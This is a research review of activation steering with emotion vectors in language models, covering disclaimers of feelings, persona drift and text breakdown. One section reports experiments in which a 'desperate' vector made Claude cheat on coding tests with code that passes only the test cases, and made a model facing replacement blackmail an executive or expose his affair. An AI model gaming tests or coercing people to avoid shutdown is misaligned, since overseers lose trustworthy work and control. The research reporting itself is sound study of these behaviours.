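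Vectors derived from stories, like those in the earlier recipe, resemble the vectors for the present speaker's emotions. If the same holds in a base model, a sad vector from stories should push whoever is speaking towards sadness, so the prompt has to make the assistant the speaker. The vector for the other party's emotion is a useful control. If adding it produces just as many "restored" answers, the scoring is probably counting sympathy as the assistant's own emotion. Dong and colleagues derived their vectors from the models' own emotional answers. Some of the sad answers may have been condolences, which would explain the reply about the lost friend.

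### One model, two opposite results

The 91% success rate mentioned earlier comes from *Do LLMs "Feel"?*, which steered the chat model Llama 3.2 3B with its own vectors. To make the vectors, the researchers wrote 160 everyday scenarios, each with a good, a neutral and a bad outcome, and used no emotion words. They told the model to reply to each of the 480 resulting texts in each of six emotions. They recorded the model's hidden state at the last token of the input, subtracted the average over the six emotions, and averaged the differences for each emotion. For the test, they removed the instruction to be emotional, used 480 new texts and added the vectors at layers 11 to 20.

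The intended emotion appeared in 99.6% of replies for happiness, 96.9% for fear, 96.0% for sadness, 93.8% for disgust, 93.3% for anger and 67.7% for surprise. GPT-4o-mini was told to judge the replies by tone and attitude, but it did not have to decide whose emotion they expressed. The texts are in the first person, so an angry reply to a user whose manager rejected a report could be expressing anger on the user's behalf.

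The same procedure gave very different results in Qwen2.5 7B, also a chat model with its own vectors. Steering succeeded in 93.3% of cases for happiness and 92.6% for surprise, but in only 4.9% for sadness, 3.7% for disgust, 0.6% for anger and none for fear. The model could write in these tones, since it did so in 87–96% of replies when plainly instructed to. The paper attributes the failure to safety training that keeps the model from expressing negative emotion when someone manipulates its internal states.

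Dong and colleagues steered the same chat model and got the opposite result, which weakens what would otherwise be striking evidence of suppression. When they added twice the vector, their classifier gave average probabilities of 95% for anger, 91% for disgust, 88% for fear and 67% for sadness. Without steering, none of the four was above 22%. The percentages from the two studies are not directly comparable, because Dong and colleagues steered all layers and all tokens, whereas the other team steered ten layers at a single token. Many of Dong and colleagues' questions also invited an emotional answer, and the two classifiers measured different things. Still, a model that fundamentally resisted negative emotion should not have responded so strongly to either design.

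More likely, the steering was too weak or applied in the wrong place to produce negative emotions in Qwen. Another experiment in the same paper supports this explanation. The researchers adjusted selected neurons and attention heads instead of the residual stream, at twice the usual scale. Steering then succeeded in 100% of Qwen's replies for disgust, 57% for sadness, 41% for fear and 18% for anger. Anger is still hard to produce this way, and post-training may be the reason. Steering the Qwen base model in the same way would test this. If anger is just as hard to produce there, post-training did not cause the difficulty.

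### What human readers notice

Nearly all of these scores come from classifiers and other language models. Diallo and colleagues had people rate the text instead. They made vectors for six emotions from about 54,000 Reddit comments and added them at eight multipliers from 0 to 0.35. For each of 19 prompts, ten participants rated every text from 0 to 7 for all six emotions and for comprehensibility. After exclusions, 190 people remained.

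The results for three emotions show the trade-off. Each cell gives the average rating for the intended emotion, followed by comprehensibility:

| Multiplier | Anger | Disgust | Fear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9, 5.9 | 0.8, 5.8 | 0.9, 5.8 |
| 0.15 | 1.6, 5.7 | 2.0, 5.7 | 2.2, 5.7 |
| 0.25 | 3.0, 5.2 | 4.5, 4.7 | 4.0, 5.2 |
| 0.35 | 3.1, 4.1 | 4.9, 2.8 | 4.8, 4.1 |

Diallo and colleagues recommend a multiplier of about 0.15, which reliably raises the intended emotion and keeps the text clear. The table supports this, but the emotion is faint at that setting, rated around 2 out of 7. Raters saw pronounced disgust or fear only at 0.25, where the text was somewhat harder to follow. A test of whether steering can restore an emotion at all would be better run above 0.15, despite some loss of clarity.

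Results varied by emotion. Joy started high, at 2.6, and peaked at 4.6, while sadness rose from 1.4 to a peak of 3.7. Surprise never rose, and it was also the least successful emotion in Llama 3.2 3B. Failure with a single emotion is therefore weak evidence about a model's emotional expression as a whole.

Raters also noticed unintended emotions. In texts steered towards anger, disgust rose from 0.7 to 2.7, almost as much as anger did, and the automatic classifier mostly detected disgust in these texts. Otherwise the classifier's scores followed the average human ratings well, with correlations from 0.76 for anger to 0.99 for disgust, except for surprise at 0.16. Individual raters agreed only modestly, but averages over ten raters were fairly reliable for every emotion except surprise. Having one person check a sample is therefore a weak test of an automatic judge.

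These ratings measure emotion in the text, not the assistant's own emotion. The prompts asked for writing such as a fairy tale, a comparison of coffee and tea, or a typical day for a family in the 1980s. With the anger vector, the family could not afford new clothes or a washing machine, but the narrator stayed calm. With the sadness vector, the children felt "unloved in a world that seems unfair". These outputs are good evidence that steering changes how a model writes about people, but they don't show how the assistant would answer if asked about itself.

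Diallo and colleagues used an "uncensored" version of the Llama 3 8B chat model, which other developers had retrained to refuse less. They chose it because it responded better to steering than the standard version in early trials, but they give no figures for the difference. If the difference holds up, the training that makes a model refuse may also make it less responsive to emotion vectors. Comparing the base, standard and uncensored versions at equal relative strengths could test this with little effort.

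### When the effect has the wrong sign

A vector can have a large, regular effect in the wrong direction. *Reproducing Emotion Vector Part I* (Hong, 2026) repeated the Claude work on the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, using 205,200 new stories and Llama's own vectors. The "hostile" vector was most active for activities that ranked low in the model's preferences, with a correlation of −0.71, compared with −0.74 in Claude.

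Hong added each of 35 emotion vectors in turn at layer 21 of Llama, at a relative strength of 0.5, while the model processed the descriptions of half of the activities. Only 3 of the vectors moved preferences in the expected direction on average. The correlation between an emotion's link to preferences and its effect under steering was −0.96, a reversal of the 0.85 found in Claude.

Hong attributes this to safety training. Positive vectors made helpful activities more attractive, as expected, but made unsafe and unpleasant ones so much less attractive that the average fell. This may be right, but in an earlier, smaller run on the same model, with the same safety training, all 10 vectors tested had effects with the expected sign, so something in the procedure must also have contributed. The two runs used different numbers of emotions and stories, and therefore different vectors.

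The effects were also very small. Hong measured preferences with Elo ratings, which convert pairwise choices into a score, as in chess. The "content" vector lowered the average rating by 4.6 points, while the gap between the best-liked and least-liked categories was 689. In Claude, "blissful" had raised the average rating by 212. The pattern across the 35 emotions is too regular to be chance, but this evidence does not show that emotion vectors have much influence on what this model prefers.

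One of Hong's criteria measured only the size of the correlation, and the reversed result passed it with a higher score than Claude's, so the sign needs a separate test. The researcher can use the earlier short-story check for this by running it in both directions. Adding the sad vector should make the stories sadder, and subtracting it should make them less sad. Dong and colleagues ran a similar test by subtracting their average vector instead of adding it, and the emotion score fell in all eleven models.

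Reporting each type of answer separately also helps. Hong's average hid a rise in one group of activities and a fall in another. Similarly, a sad vector might increase sympathy for the user but reduce the assistant's statements about its own sadness, and a single sadness score would hide both changes.

### Changed conduct without visible emotion

A vector can also have a strong effect that a reader of the answers would miss. In the programming test described at the start, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to write a function that adds up a list of numbers. Sofroniew and colleagues made it cheat every time by steering it with its own "desperate" vector.

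Steered at a relative strength of 0.05, Claude noticed that the numbers in the test lists were evenly spaced, so a formula could replace the addition. Its program checked only ten numbers in a list before applying the formula. It passed the tests but would give wrong totals for many other lists. The reasoning in the example is orderly and technical throughout.

Across seven such tasks, the rate of cheating rose from about 5% at a strength of −0.1 to about 70% at +0.1. The "calm" vector had the opposite effect, lowering the rate from about 65% to 10%. Subtracting calm at 0.05 made Claude cheat every time on the list task, as did the earlier intervention of equal size, but this time its writing was visibly agitated: "WAIT. WAIT WAIT WAIT."

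Desperation sometimes shows in the text. In another test, an earlier version of the same model played an email assistant that learns it is about to be replaced and that the executive responsible is having an affair. Without steering, it resorted to blackmail in 22% of runs. Steering with the "desperate" vector at 0.05 raised this to 72%, and the model's reasoning became frantic. Whether the emotion shows may depend on the kind of text, since a plea for survival has more room for despair than a note on summing a list.

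Counting only one kind of behavior can also make a model seem more restrained than it is. With the "angry" vector, the blackmail rate peaked at a strength of only 0.025 and then declined. At 0.1, the model angrily told the whole company about the affair, which left it nothing to blackmail the executive with.

Flat answers therefore do not prove that a base-derived vector is inactive. The researcher can also run the impossible programming task with the same vector at the same strength. If the "desperate" vector makes the chat model cheat far more often than random vectors do, while its answers about its own feelings stay as even-tempered as before, then the vector still affects the chat model's behavior, and the missing emotion in its answers needs another explanation. If cheating doesn't increase either, the vector may have failed to transfer.

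## When the assistant answers with a disclaimer

A chat model may keep saying it has no feelings even after a researcher adds a sadness vector. The vector may be too weak, or post-training may have suppressed sadness. The vector may also be working as intended while something unrelated to sadness produces the disclaimer.

### Why a disclaimer can survive steering

Emotion can be active inside a chat model that denies having any. *The Geometry of “As an AI, I Don’t Have Feelings”* (2026) describes open models that received good and bad news, such as a cancer in remission or children trapped by a flood. Their internal states changed with the news along a direction that separates pleasant from unpleasant text, but their answers about their own feelings usually stayed the same.

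A model writes its answer one token at a time, so the opening words strongly influence the rest. The question about feelings and the template's marker for the assistant's turn both make an opening such as "As an AI" more likely, and a denial of feelings is then likely to follow. Adding a sad vector makes sad words more likely without necessarily making that opening less likely.

Earlier answers can have the same effect. In *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (2026), which compares 115 models, a denial of consciousness in the first turn was the best predictor of a denial in the third. Researchers running a steering experiment should therefore ask each question in a new conversation.

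Suppose a state has two numbers, one for sadness and one for the tendency to disclaim, and the chat model disclaims whenever the second number is above 4. Before the answer the state is (0, 6), and the average length of the residual stream at this layer is 10. Adding the sad direction (1, 0) at a relative strength of 0.5 gives

(0, 6) + 5 × (1, 0) = (5, 6).

The state has now moved far along the sad vector, but the model still disclaims. If the sad vector instead pointed slightly against the disclaimer direction, with a cosine of −0.2, lowering the state's component along the disclaimer direction from 6 to 4 would take a push of 2/0.2 = 10, or a relative strength of 1.0. Subtracting the disclaimer direction itself would take a relative strength of only 0.2. A researcher who used only the sad vector could mistake the strength needed to remove a disclaimer for the strength of suppressed sadness.

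No one appears to have published a measurement of the angle between an emotion vector and a disclaimer direction. Measuring it would take little compute, since both vectors come from averages of activations.

### What the chat template does

Maczan's comparison of chat models with and without their templates gives the most direct evidence about what controls disclaimers. It covered eight pairs of base and chat models from the Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Qwen families. Each model answered 40 prompts ten times in each condition, for a total of 9,600 answers. Ten of the prompts asked the model to talk about itself, for example by describing what happens computationally as it writes.

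Claude Opus 4.8 scored every answer for disclaimers, for an "experiential" voice ("I feel", "I wonder") and, from 0 to 2, for how much the model referred to itself. These are the averages for the ten prompts about the self:

| | Base model, plain text | Chat model, plain text | Chat model, template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a disclaimer | 12% | 36% | 53% |
| Answers with an experiential voice | 5.5% | 15% | 1% |
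| Self-reference score | 0.72 | 1.27 | 1.90 |

In plain text, the chat models disclaimed three times as often as the base models, but they also claimed experiences nearly three times as often. This is probably partly because they talked about themselves more, since an answer about something else contains neither kind of statement. Adding the template raised disclaimers further and almost eliminated claims of experience. Both effects appeared in all eight chat models.

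When asked "What does it feel like to be you?" with the chat template, the Gemma 2 9B chat model denied having feelings or personal experiences. Without the template, the same model wrote of "a ceaseless river of data flowing through me, shaping me, defining me".

Both labels cover more than emotion. "I can't truly understand" counts as a disclaimer although it concerns an ability, and "I wonder" counts as experiential although it hardly expresses a feeling. The 15% therefore doesn't measure how often the assistant expresses emotion, and a study of sadness needs a narrower label.

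### Steering the disclaimer itself

Maczan also derived a disclaimer direction from each of three chat models by subtracting the average activation when the model was not disclaiming from the average when it was. He steered each model with its own direction, multiplied by 2, at a middle layer and at every generated token. The table gives the share of answers with a disclaimer:

| Chat model | Plain text | Plain text, direction added | Template | Template, direction added | Template, direction subtracted |
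|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 28% | 50% | 40% | 70% | 30% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33% | 53% | 52% | 70% | 25% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 52% | 75% | 75% | 90% | 65% |

Adding the direction to plain-text prompts raised every model's disclaimer rate to at least the rate seen with the template. A vector can therefore reproduce this effect of the template, though the experiment doesn't show how the template itself produces it.

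Subtracting the direction was less effective. Gemma still disclaimed in 65% of its answers, and stronger steering soon damaged the text. These are the results with the template, pooled over the three models, which disclaimed in 54% of answers without steering:

| Multiplier | Disclaimers, direction added | Disclaimers, direction subtracted | Broken answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 50% | 0% |
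| 2 | 77% | 40% | 0.8% |
| 3 | 65% | 5% | 15% |
| 6 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

At a multiplier of 3, subtraction nearly eliminated disclaimers, but 15% of the answers were broken. Broken text contains no disclaimers, so counting disclaimers alone would make a multiplier of 6 look best. The multipliers are not relative strengths, so a multiplier of 2 may have steered each model by a different amount.

Random vectors of the same length had little effect in Llama and Gemma, but in Qwen the random vector lowered the disclaimer rate by 25 percentage points. Subtracting Qwen's disclaimer direction lowered the rate by only 10 points, so the 10-point drop is no evidence that the direction controls disclaimers. Adding the direction raised the rate by 30 points, which is better evidence because the random vector lowered the rate.

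Maczan has no confirmed explanation for the random vector's effect. Many kinds of disturbance may suppress Qwen's disclaimer, or this particular random direction may have been unusual. Until tests of more random vectors settle this, a researcher who adds a sad vector to Qwen and sees disclaimers fall by 25 points can't attribute the drop to sadness.

### Fewer disclaimers without more emotion

Maczan found that the directions for claiming and disclaiming experiences had cosines between 0.17 and 0.44 in the three steered models. The directions are mostly separate, not opposite ends of one scale, which would give a cosine near −1. They may overlap because both involve text about the model itself.

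If the cosine between the disclaimer and experiential directions is 0.44, subtracting 10 units of the disclaimer direction also moves the state 4.4 units backward along the experiential direction, which could make claims of experience slightly less likely. In the experiment, however, subtracting the disclaimer direction reduced disclaimers and left the experiential voice mostly unchanged. Adding the experiential direction raised the experiential rate in Llama and Gemma but not in Qwen, which used that voice too rarely for a clean estimate of the direction. Maczan compares the two voices to separate "buttons" rather than one "slider".

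*The Geometry of “As an AI, I Don’t Have Feelings”* reports a similar separation from a different intervention. Instead of subtracting a fixed amount, it removes whatever part of the state h lies along the denial direction v, which has length 1:

h′ = h − (h · v)v.

The intervention produced answers that varied with the news in only 4 of 16 models. Qwen 2.5 72B responded to the news of the remission with "gratitude and relief" and to the flood with "sorrow and urgency". In other models, the disclaimer persisted or the text collapsed. Some dropped the disclaimer but gave the same answer to good and bad news.

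Even the Qwen answers are weaker evidence of restored emotion than they look. Sorrow is an appropriate response to reading about trapped children, so the model could produce the right word from the scenario alone. The article reports that holding the state fixed along the pleasant–unpleasant direction made the answers uniform again. This links the answers to an internal representation of valence, but that representation might be the model's assessment of the scenario rather than an emotion it assigns to the assistant.

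Directions with no obvious emotional content can also control disclaimers. In *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025) found that suppressing internal features related to deception sharply increased models' reports of experience, and that amplifying those features reduced such reports. They suggest that the models may be role-playing when they deny experience, but acknowledge that suppressing the features may simply relax a trained habit of compliance.

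In *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Large Language Models*, Kaiser and Enderby (2026) questioned Qwen, Llama and GPT-OSS models with 0.6 to 120 billion parameters. The models consistently said that humans are conscious and denied that they themselves are. Classifiers trained to detect the models' underlying beliefs gave no clear evidence that these denials were untruthful. A researcher who removes a disclaimer therefore has no good reason to treat the next answer as the model's hidden opinion.

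The baseline procedure scores disclaimers and emotional expression separately because a vector can change one without much changing the other. Suppose a chat model disclaims in 60 of 100 answers and expresses sadness in 2. With one sad vector, it disclaims in 20 and expresses sadness in 5, and most of the remaining answers are polite remarks such as "I'm ready to help". With another, it still disclaims in 60 but expresses sadness in 35, often after the disclaimer. The first vector looks better if only disclaimers are counted, although the second restores far more sadness.

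### Mixed answers

Some of the clearest mixed answers come from an early blog post by vgel, *Representation Engineering Mistral-7B an Acid Trip*. vgel steered a Mistral 7B chat model with a happy–sad vector and asked it, "What does being an AI feel like?" The vector came from the same model, by contrasting instructions to act extremely happy with instructions to act extremely sad.

*Angular Steering* (2025) asked "How are you feeling today" and rotated the model's activations between sadness and happiness instead of adding a vector. The examples below are real except where the table marks them as invented:

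| Kind of answer | Example | Disclaimer | Own emotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclaimer alone | "I don't have feelings or experiences." (Mistral, unsteered) | Yes | No |
| Disclaimer in a sad tone | "I'm only a program. No one is here to feel anything." (invented) | Yes | Unclear |
| Disclaimer followed by emotion | A denial of human-like feeling, then "I struggle to find the motivation" (Mistral, happy vector subtracted) | Yes | Yes |
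| Emotion voiced as an AI | "being an AI is absolutely fantastic!" (Mistral, happy vector added) | No | Yes |
| Numbness | "nothing left to feel anymore. just numb." (rotation towards sadness) | No | Yes |

A search for phrases such as "no feelings" would wrongly count the last example as a disclaimer. The speaker denies having feelings, but as a depressed person might, and doesn't mention being an AI. In another answer from *Angular Steering*, the speaker calls itself "a collection of bytes" and then says it feels "the weight of the countless thoughts and feelings" people have expressed. This answer is emotional expression, not a disclaimer, even though the speaker presents itself as a machine.

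Sad-toned disclaimers are the hardest to score because their literal claim and tone conflict. One solution is to shuffle disclaimers from steered and unsteered runs and ask people to rate their sadness. If the steered ones are reliably sadder, and random vectors don't have the same effect, the sad vector is affecting the text even though the answers are still denials of having feelings. It would be wrong to score such an answer as either a complete failure of steering or a claim to be sad.

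Scorers should also note whether the speaker is still an AI. The speaker in Dong and colleagues' example has a stomach. An answer that begins "Being a language model is lonely tonight" (also invented) would be much better evidence that the assistant itself had become more expressive.

### When steering shifts every answer

A researcher could avoid these judgements by asking yes-or-no questions, but steering can shift the answer regardless of the question. For example, a vector might make "yes" more likely for both "Are you feeling something right now?" and "Is the Earth flat?"

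In a July 2026 experiment, a researcher tested for this in the Qwen3 chat models with 32 and 235 billion parameters. The researcher added each model's own vectors for five pleasant emotions, such as bliss, and five unpleasant ones, such as terror, at relative strengths of up to 0.1. The models kept their chat template and had to answer only YES or NO.

The measure was the gap between the model's logits for "yes" and "no", the scores it converts into probabilities. If the gap for a question is −10, "yes" has about a 0.005% chance against "no". If steering raises the gap to −4, a large shift, "yes" still has only about a 1.8% chance, so the written answer would almost always remain "no". A change in the gap can reveal an influence that the written answers don't show, but it should not be reported as a change of answer.

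Six questions were about the self, on matters such as subjective experience, present feelings and desires. Another 20 were about plain facts, ten with the correct answer "no" and ten with "yes". The researcher subtracted the average shift on the factual questions from the average shift on the questions about the self. The difference would have been close to zero if steering had merely favoured the word "yes".

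In both models, steering moved answers to questions about the self further towards "yes" than answers to factual questions. In the larger model, bliss, ecstasy and euphoria raised the gap by roughly 10 to 12 for questions about present feelings. Unpleasant emotions had less consistent effects. But the overall difference was not statistically significant in either model, with p-values of about 0.09 and 0.13.

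The comparison with factual questions has a weakness, because steering may make a model less certain of everything and pull firm "yes" and firm "no" answers towards the middle. On a balanced set of factual questions, these shifts largely cancel out. On questions about its own experience, a chat model usually starts from a firm "no", so the same loss of certainty looks like a move towards claiming feelings.

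The same researcher had earlier found this pull towards the middle when injecting vectors for 50 ordinary nouns into 14 open models. In the emotion experiment, the researcher therefore used the control questions to estimate how far an answer should move given its starting gap. Answers to most of the questions about the self moved further than estimated, which suggests that loss of certainty did not fully explain the movement.

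Other controls gave less clear results. Answers to questions about the model that did not concern experience, such as whether a company created it, moved 48% as much as answers to the main questions in the smaller model and 29% as much in the larger. In the smaller model, the emotion vectors did not clearly outperform a random vector. In the larger model, they clearly outperformed a random vector but not the average of all the emotion vectors. The effect may therefore depend partly on emotion in general and little on bliss or terror specifically.

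The same problem can affect written answers. If steering makes the model less certain of its standard opening, disclaimers will become rarer whichever emotion the researcher adds. The random vectors in the full comparison can help reveal this. A sad vector should also make the model more likely to claim sadness than happiness, which a general loss of certainty would not explain.

### Whether the disclaimer belongs to the assistant

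Disclaimers may also become rarer because the model is no longer speaking as the assistant. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied this possibility in *The Assistant Axis*, using the chat versions of Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They had the models play 275 characters, from consultants to ghosts, and averaged the models' activations. The Assistant Axis is the average for the default assistant minus the average for the characters, so a high score along it means the model is acting as its usual assistant.

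The team then told the models to take on roles such as economist or lawyer and asked who they were. Without steering, the models typically still identified as AIs. When asked where it came from as an economist, Qwen said a laboratory in China had developed it. When steered away from the assistant, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. Qwen was the most likely of the three to adopt a human persona, while Gemma tended toward nonhuman characters. With extreme steering, Llama's and Gemma's answers became mystical and theatrical.

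In this test, moving the model away from the assistant end of the axis was enough to replace "I am a large-scale language model" with a human life story, without any added sadness or joy. An emotion vector could do the same by accident if it points partly in that direction. Vectors for intense emotions are the most likely to cause this problem, because "dramatic" is among the traits at the end farthest from the assistant in Qwen, and Gemma's default assistant resembles "calm".

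The axis seems to predate the assistant's AI identity. Lu and colleagues added the chat-derived axis to the base versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and had them complete sentences such as "My job is to". The completions more often described therapists, consultants and other helpful people. The team infers that the assistant grew out of such human characters and that post-training later attached the idea of being an AI. If so, there is little reason to expect a sad vector derived from a base model's processing of stories about people to oppose the disclaimer, because the disclaimer depends on an AI identity that the characters in those stories lack.

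Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Many Are My Names*, found a similar division in the small chat model Gemma 3 4B. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into simpler features, to find features that bring out the assistant when amplified. Amplifying some of them led role-played characters to admit to being an AI. These features were active both for the default assistant and for characters the model played in conversation, but by the middle layers none were still active for characters in stories. The result is tentative because there were only five such features at one layer and two at a later one. It is consistent with how easily chat models write about a sad character while denying that they are sad themselves.

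The prompt can also change which persona answers, even without steering. Danilov and colleagues found that strong emotion from the user sometimes put the default assistant into a theatrical, immersed state. Gemma entered it immediately, while a Llama model drifted into it over several turns. Lu and colleagues found that, in long conversations, users' emotional disclosures and demands that the model describe inner experience moved all three of their models away from the assistant persona. Steered answers therefore need to be compared with unsteered answers to the same emotional prompts.

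These findings link the disclaimer to the assistant's identity, but an assistant can identify as an AI and still express emotion, as Mistral did when it called being an AI fantastic. Maczan found separate directions for disclaimers and claims of experience, and he points out that a single axis doesn't capture this result. He did not measure how either direction relates to the Assistant Axis.

One way to separate the two effects is to keep the model from leaving the assistant persona while the sad vector is active. Lu and colleagues developed activation capping, which can be used for this. When the state's score along the Assistant Axis falls below a chosen minimum, the method adds just enough of the axis to raise the score to that minimum. With a minimum of 5, it raises a score of 3 by 2 and leaves a score of 6 unchanged. In one conversation about AI consciousness, capping made Qwen hedge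 instead of encouraging the user's delusions.

A researcher could run the sad vector with and without the cap. If the model expresses sadness as an AI in both conditions, the effect does not depend on replacing the assistant. If the sadness disappears under the cap, the vector was probably changing the speaker, although the cap may also bring back the disclaimer directly. Gemma 2 27B is a convenient model to start with because Hollowell's base-derived emotion vectors and the Assistant Axis both exist for it. The cosine between each emotion vector and the axis would show, before any steering, which emotions push the speaker away from the assistant.

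## When coherence breaks down

Steering can make a chat model more emotional only up to the strength at which its text becomes incoherent. In Maczan's disclaimer experiment, the highest strength made every answer incoherent. A researcher therefore has to recognise incoherence and find the strengths that change the answer without causing it.

### Why strong steering damages text

A model's later layers learned to process the states that its earlier layers compute from real text. In the earlier two-number example, unemotional text gave the state (8, −6), and adding the sad vector (3, 4) once moved it to (11, −2), where the states of sad texts lie. Adding the vector four times instead gives (20, 10), which is far from the states of both unemotional and sad texts. The later layers still turn this state into a word, but they were not trained on states like it.

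Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, turned this explanation into equations. They steered the chat versions of Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B and measured preference and utility. Preference is how much more probability the model gives to an answer with the target trait than to a matched answer without it. Utility is the probability it gives to the two well-formed answers together. Preference rose in proportion to steering strength at low strengths, then levelled off. Utility was highest with almost no steering and declined as steering grew stronger in either direction.

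Their equations multiply both quantities by a factor D, which falls from 1 towards 0 as steering moves the state away from normal ones. In simplified form, with m for the strength,

preference = αmD and utility = γD.

α depends on how well the vector aligns with the trait, and γ is the unsteered utility. This example uses α = 2, γ = 6 and D = 1/(1 + m²/25), one of the shapes the formula allows. Both results are log-odds, so 0 means even chances.

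| Strength m | D | Preference | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 6.0 |
| 1 | 0.96 | 1.9 | 5.8 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 5.0 | 3.0 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 4.0 | 1.2 |
| 20 | 0.06 | 2.4 | 0.4 |

Beyond a strength of 5, more steering makes the text worse and weakens the trait. The full equations fit most of the measurements with R² above 0.95. This is weaker support for the explanation than it sounds, because the curves have several adjustable constants and D comes from the same measurements it is meant to explain.

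Steered text often repeats itself, which unfamiliar states alone do not explain. The likely reason is that steering adds the same vector at every token. A sadness vector makes "lonely" more likely at each step, even right after the model has written "lonely". Language models also tend to reuse words already in the text, so each repetition makes another more likely.

Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) provide evidence for this in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*. They steered two large chat models towards honesty or compassion, using vectors from the same models. One method added a constant vector, and another, similar to the activation capping described earlier, acted only on tokens whose score along the vector was too low. Over several turns, constant steering produced a lot of repetition, while the selective method produced much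 less and still kept the trait.

Steering less often also seems to allow greater strength. In *VERS*, Vitenko (2026) steered the small model Qwen3 1.7B with a direction that shortens reasoning, adding it only at paragraph breaks. The added vector was as long as the state it was added to (a relative strength of 1.0), yet accuracy on a school mathematics test fell by only 0.8 percentage points. Vitenko did not test the same direction at every token, so the spacing may not be the whole reason.

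### Nine small models and their own vectors

Jeong directly compared how base and chat models break down under steering. The nine models were GPT-2 and the base and chat versions of Gemma 3 1B, Qwen 2.5 1.5B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B. Five tests steered text from aggressive to calm, neutral to hostile, sad to happy, neutral to desperate, and calm to its opposite. A sixth raised the steering strength from 0.005 to 0.05 in five steps. Jeong took the model's most likely token at each step of generation, so each setting gives a single output.

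Each model appears to have been steered with its own vectors, so the results compare base models steered with base-derived vectors to chat models steered with chat-derived vectors. They cannot show what a base-derived vector does in a chat model.

A separate emotion classifier found the expected shift in 37 of 40 pairs of outputs. In GPT-2, steering from aggressive to calm had a sharp threshold between strengths of 0.01 and 0.02, where the classifier's probability for anger fell from 0.945 to 0.041 and its probability for joy rose from 0.001 to 0.527. These results are good evidence that the vectors affect emotional tone but no evidence that the outputs are coherent, since a classifier may well label "contentment contentment contentment" as joy.

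Jeong also reports that post-training made some models more sensitive to steering. The ratio of chat to base sensitivity was 1.21 for Gemma 2, 1.33 for Llama 3.2 and 1.01 for Qwen 2.5. These figures match the average change in the models' internal scores along the emotion vectors. In Gemma 2, for example, happy steering raised the score by 136 in the base model and 173 in the chat model, a ratio of 1.27.

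Part of that change is the vector Jeong added. In the earlier example with average lengths of 10 and 12, equal relative strengths give a ratio of 1.2 before either model has responded, so the ratios do not show that the chat models' answers became more emotional. Jeong gives no ratio for Gemma 3, where the chat model's change was twice as large as the base model's for calm but only slightly more than half as large for happy.

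### What perplexity measures and misses

To measure coherence, Jeong had another language model score the steered text by perplexity. If that model gives the successive tokens of a text the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, then

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + … + ln pₙ)/n).

A text in which every token has a probability of 1/20 has a perplexity of 20. Word salad in which every token has a probability of 1/2,000 has a perplexity of 2,000. If a text repeats the word "contentment" ten times, with a probability of 1/1,000 for the first and 0.9 for each of the rest, its perplexity is about 2.2. This is much lower than the perplexity of ordinary prose, although the text is useless.

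The two failures can even cancel out. If half the tokens are salad at 1/2,000 and half are repetitions at 0.9, the perplexity is about 47, which looks normal. These are Jeong's results at the lowest and highest strengths:

| Model | Version | Jeong's label | Ratio | Perplexity at 0.005 | Perplexity at 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Base | Surgical | 1.7 | 29.8 | 52.1 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Base | Surgical | 0.2 | 29.8 | 5.0 |
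| Gemma 2 2B | Chat | Surgical | 0.9 | 47.5 | 41.4 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Base | Repetitive | 0.6 | 39.8 | 25.1 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Chat | Repetitive | 0.3 | 60.5 | 19.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Base | Explosive | 125 | 14.9 | 1,869.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Chat | Explosive | 44 | 28.7 | 1,252.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Base | Explosive | 12 | 78.8 | 958.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Chat | Explosive | 24 | 40.8 | 958.8 |

Jeong calls steering "surgical" when it changes the emotion and leaves the text coherent. That label is doubtful for base Gemma 2, whose perplexity fell to 5.0, about a sixth of its starting value and far below where either Gemma 3 model ended. Jeong calls the Gemma 3 models repetitive and explains in a footnote that their low perplexity comes from predictable repetition. The same could be true of base Gemma 2. Without a count of repeated words or a reading of the text, its low perplexity is a warning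 sign. The label is more plausible for the chat version, whose perplexity hardly changed. Jeong suggests that steering may have made that model's text more coherent, but slightly more repetition would have the same effect on perplexity.

Jeong attributes the repetition to the limited capacity of one-billion-parameter models. GPT-2 has an eighth as many parameters and did not repeat itself this way, so size cannot be the whole explanation.

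Much of the difference between the base and chat ratios comes from the models' starting perplexities, so the ratios alone don't show that post-training made Llama sturdier and Qwen more fragile. Base Llama ended at 1.5 times the chat model's perplexity but started at about half of it, which makes its ratio nearly three times as large. The two Qwen models ended at exactly the same perplexity, so their ratios differ only because of where they started. Such an exact match between two different models is suspicious. Both may have produced the same broken text, or the table may contain an error. Either way, one output at each of two strengths is not enough to establish whether base or chat models break down sooner.

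### Signs of breakdown and tests for them

Since perplexity cannot tell the failures apart, each needs its own test:

| Sign | Test |
|---|---|
| Repeated words | Number of different adjacent word pairs divided by the number of all pairs |
| Word salad | Perplexity far above that of emotional text written by people |
| Switch of language | Share of letters outside the script of the prompt |
| Emoji and invented words | Emoji per 100 words, and share of words missing from a dictionary |
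| Lost topic | A judge sees the answer and picks the question it belongs to from four |
| Lost dialogue roles | Speaker labels or template markers inside the answer |
| Near-empty answer | A minimum number of words |
| Invented facts | Statements that the prompt contradicts or does not support |

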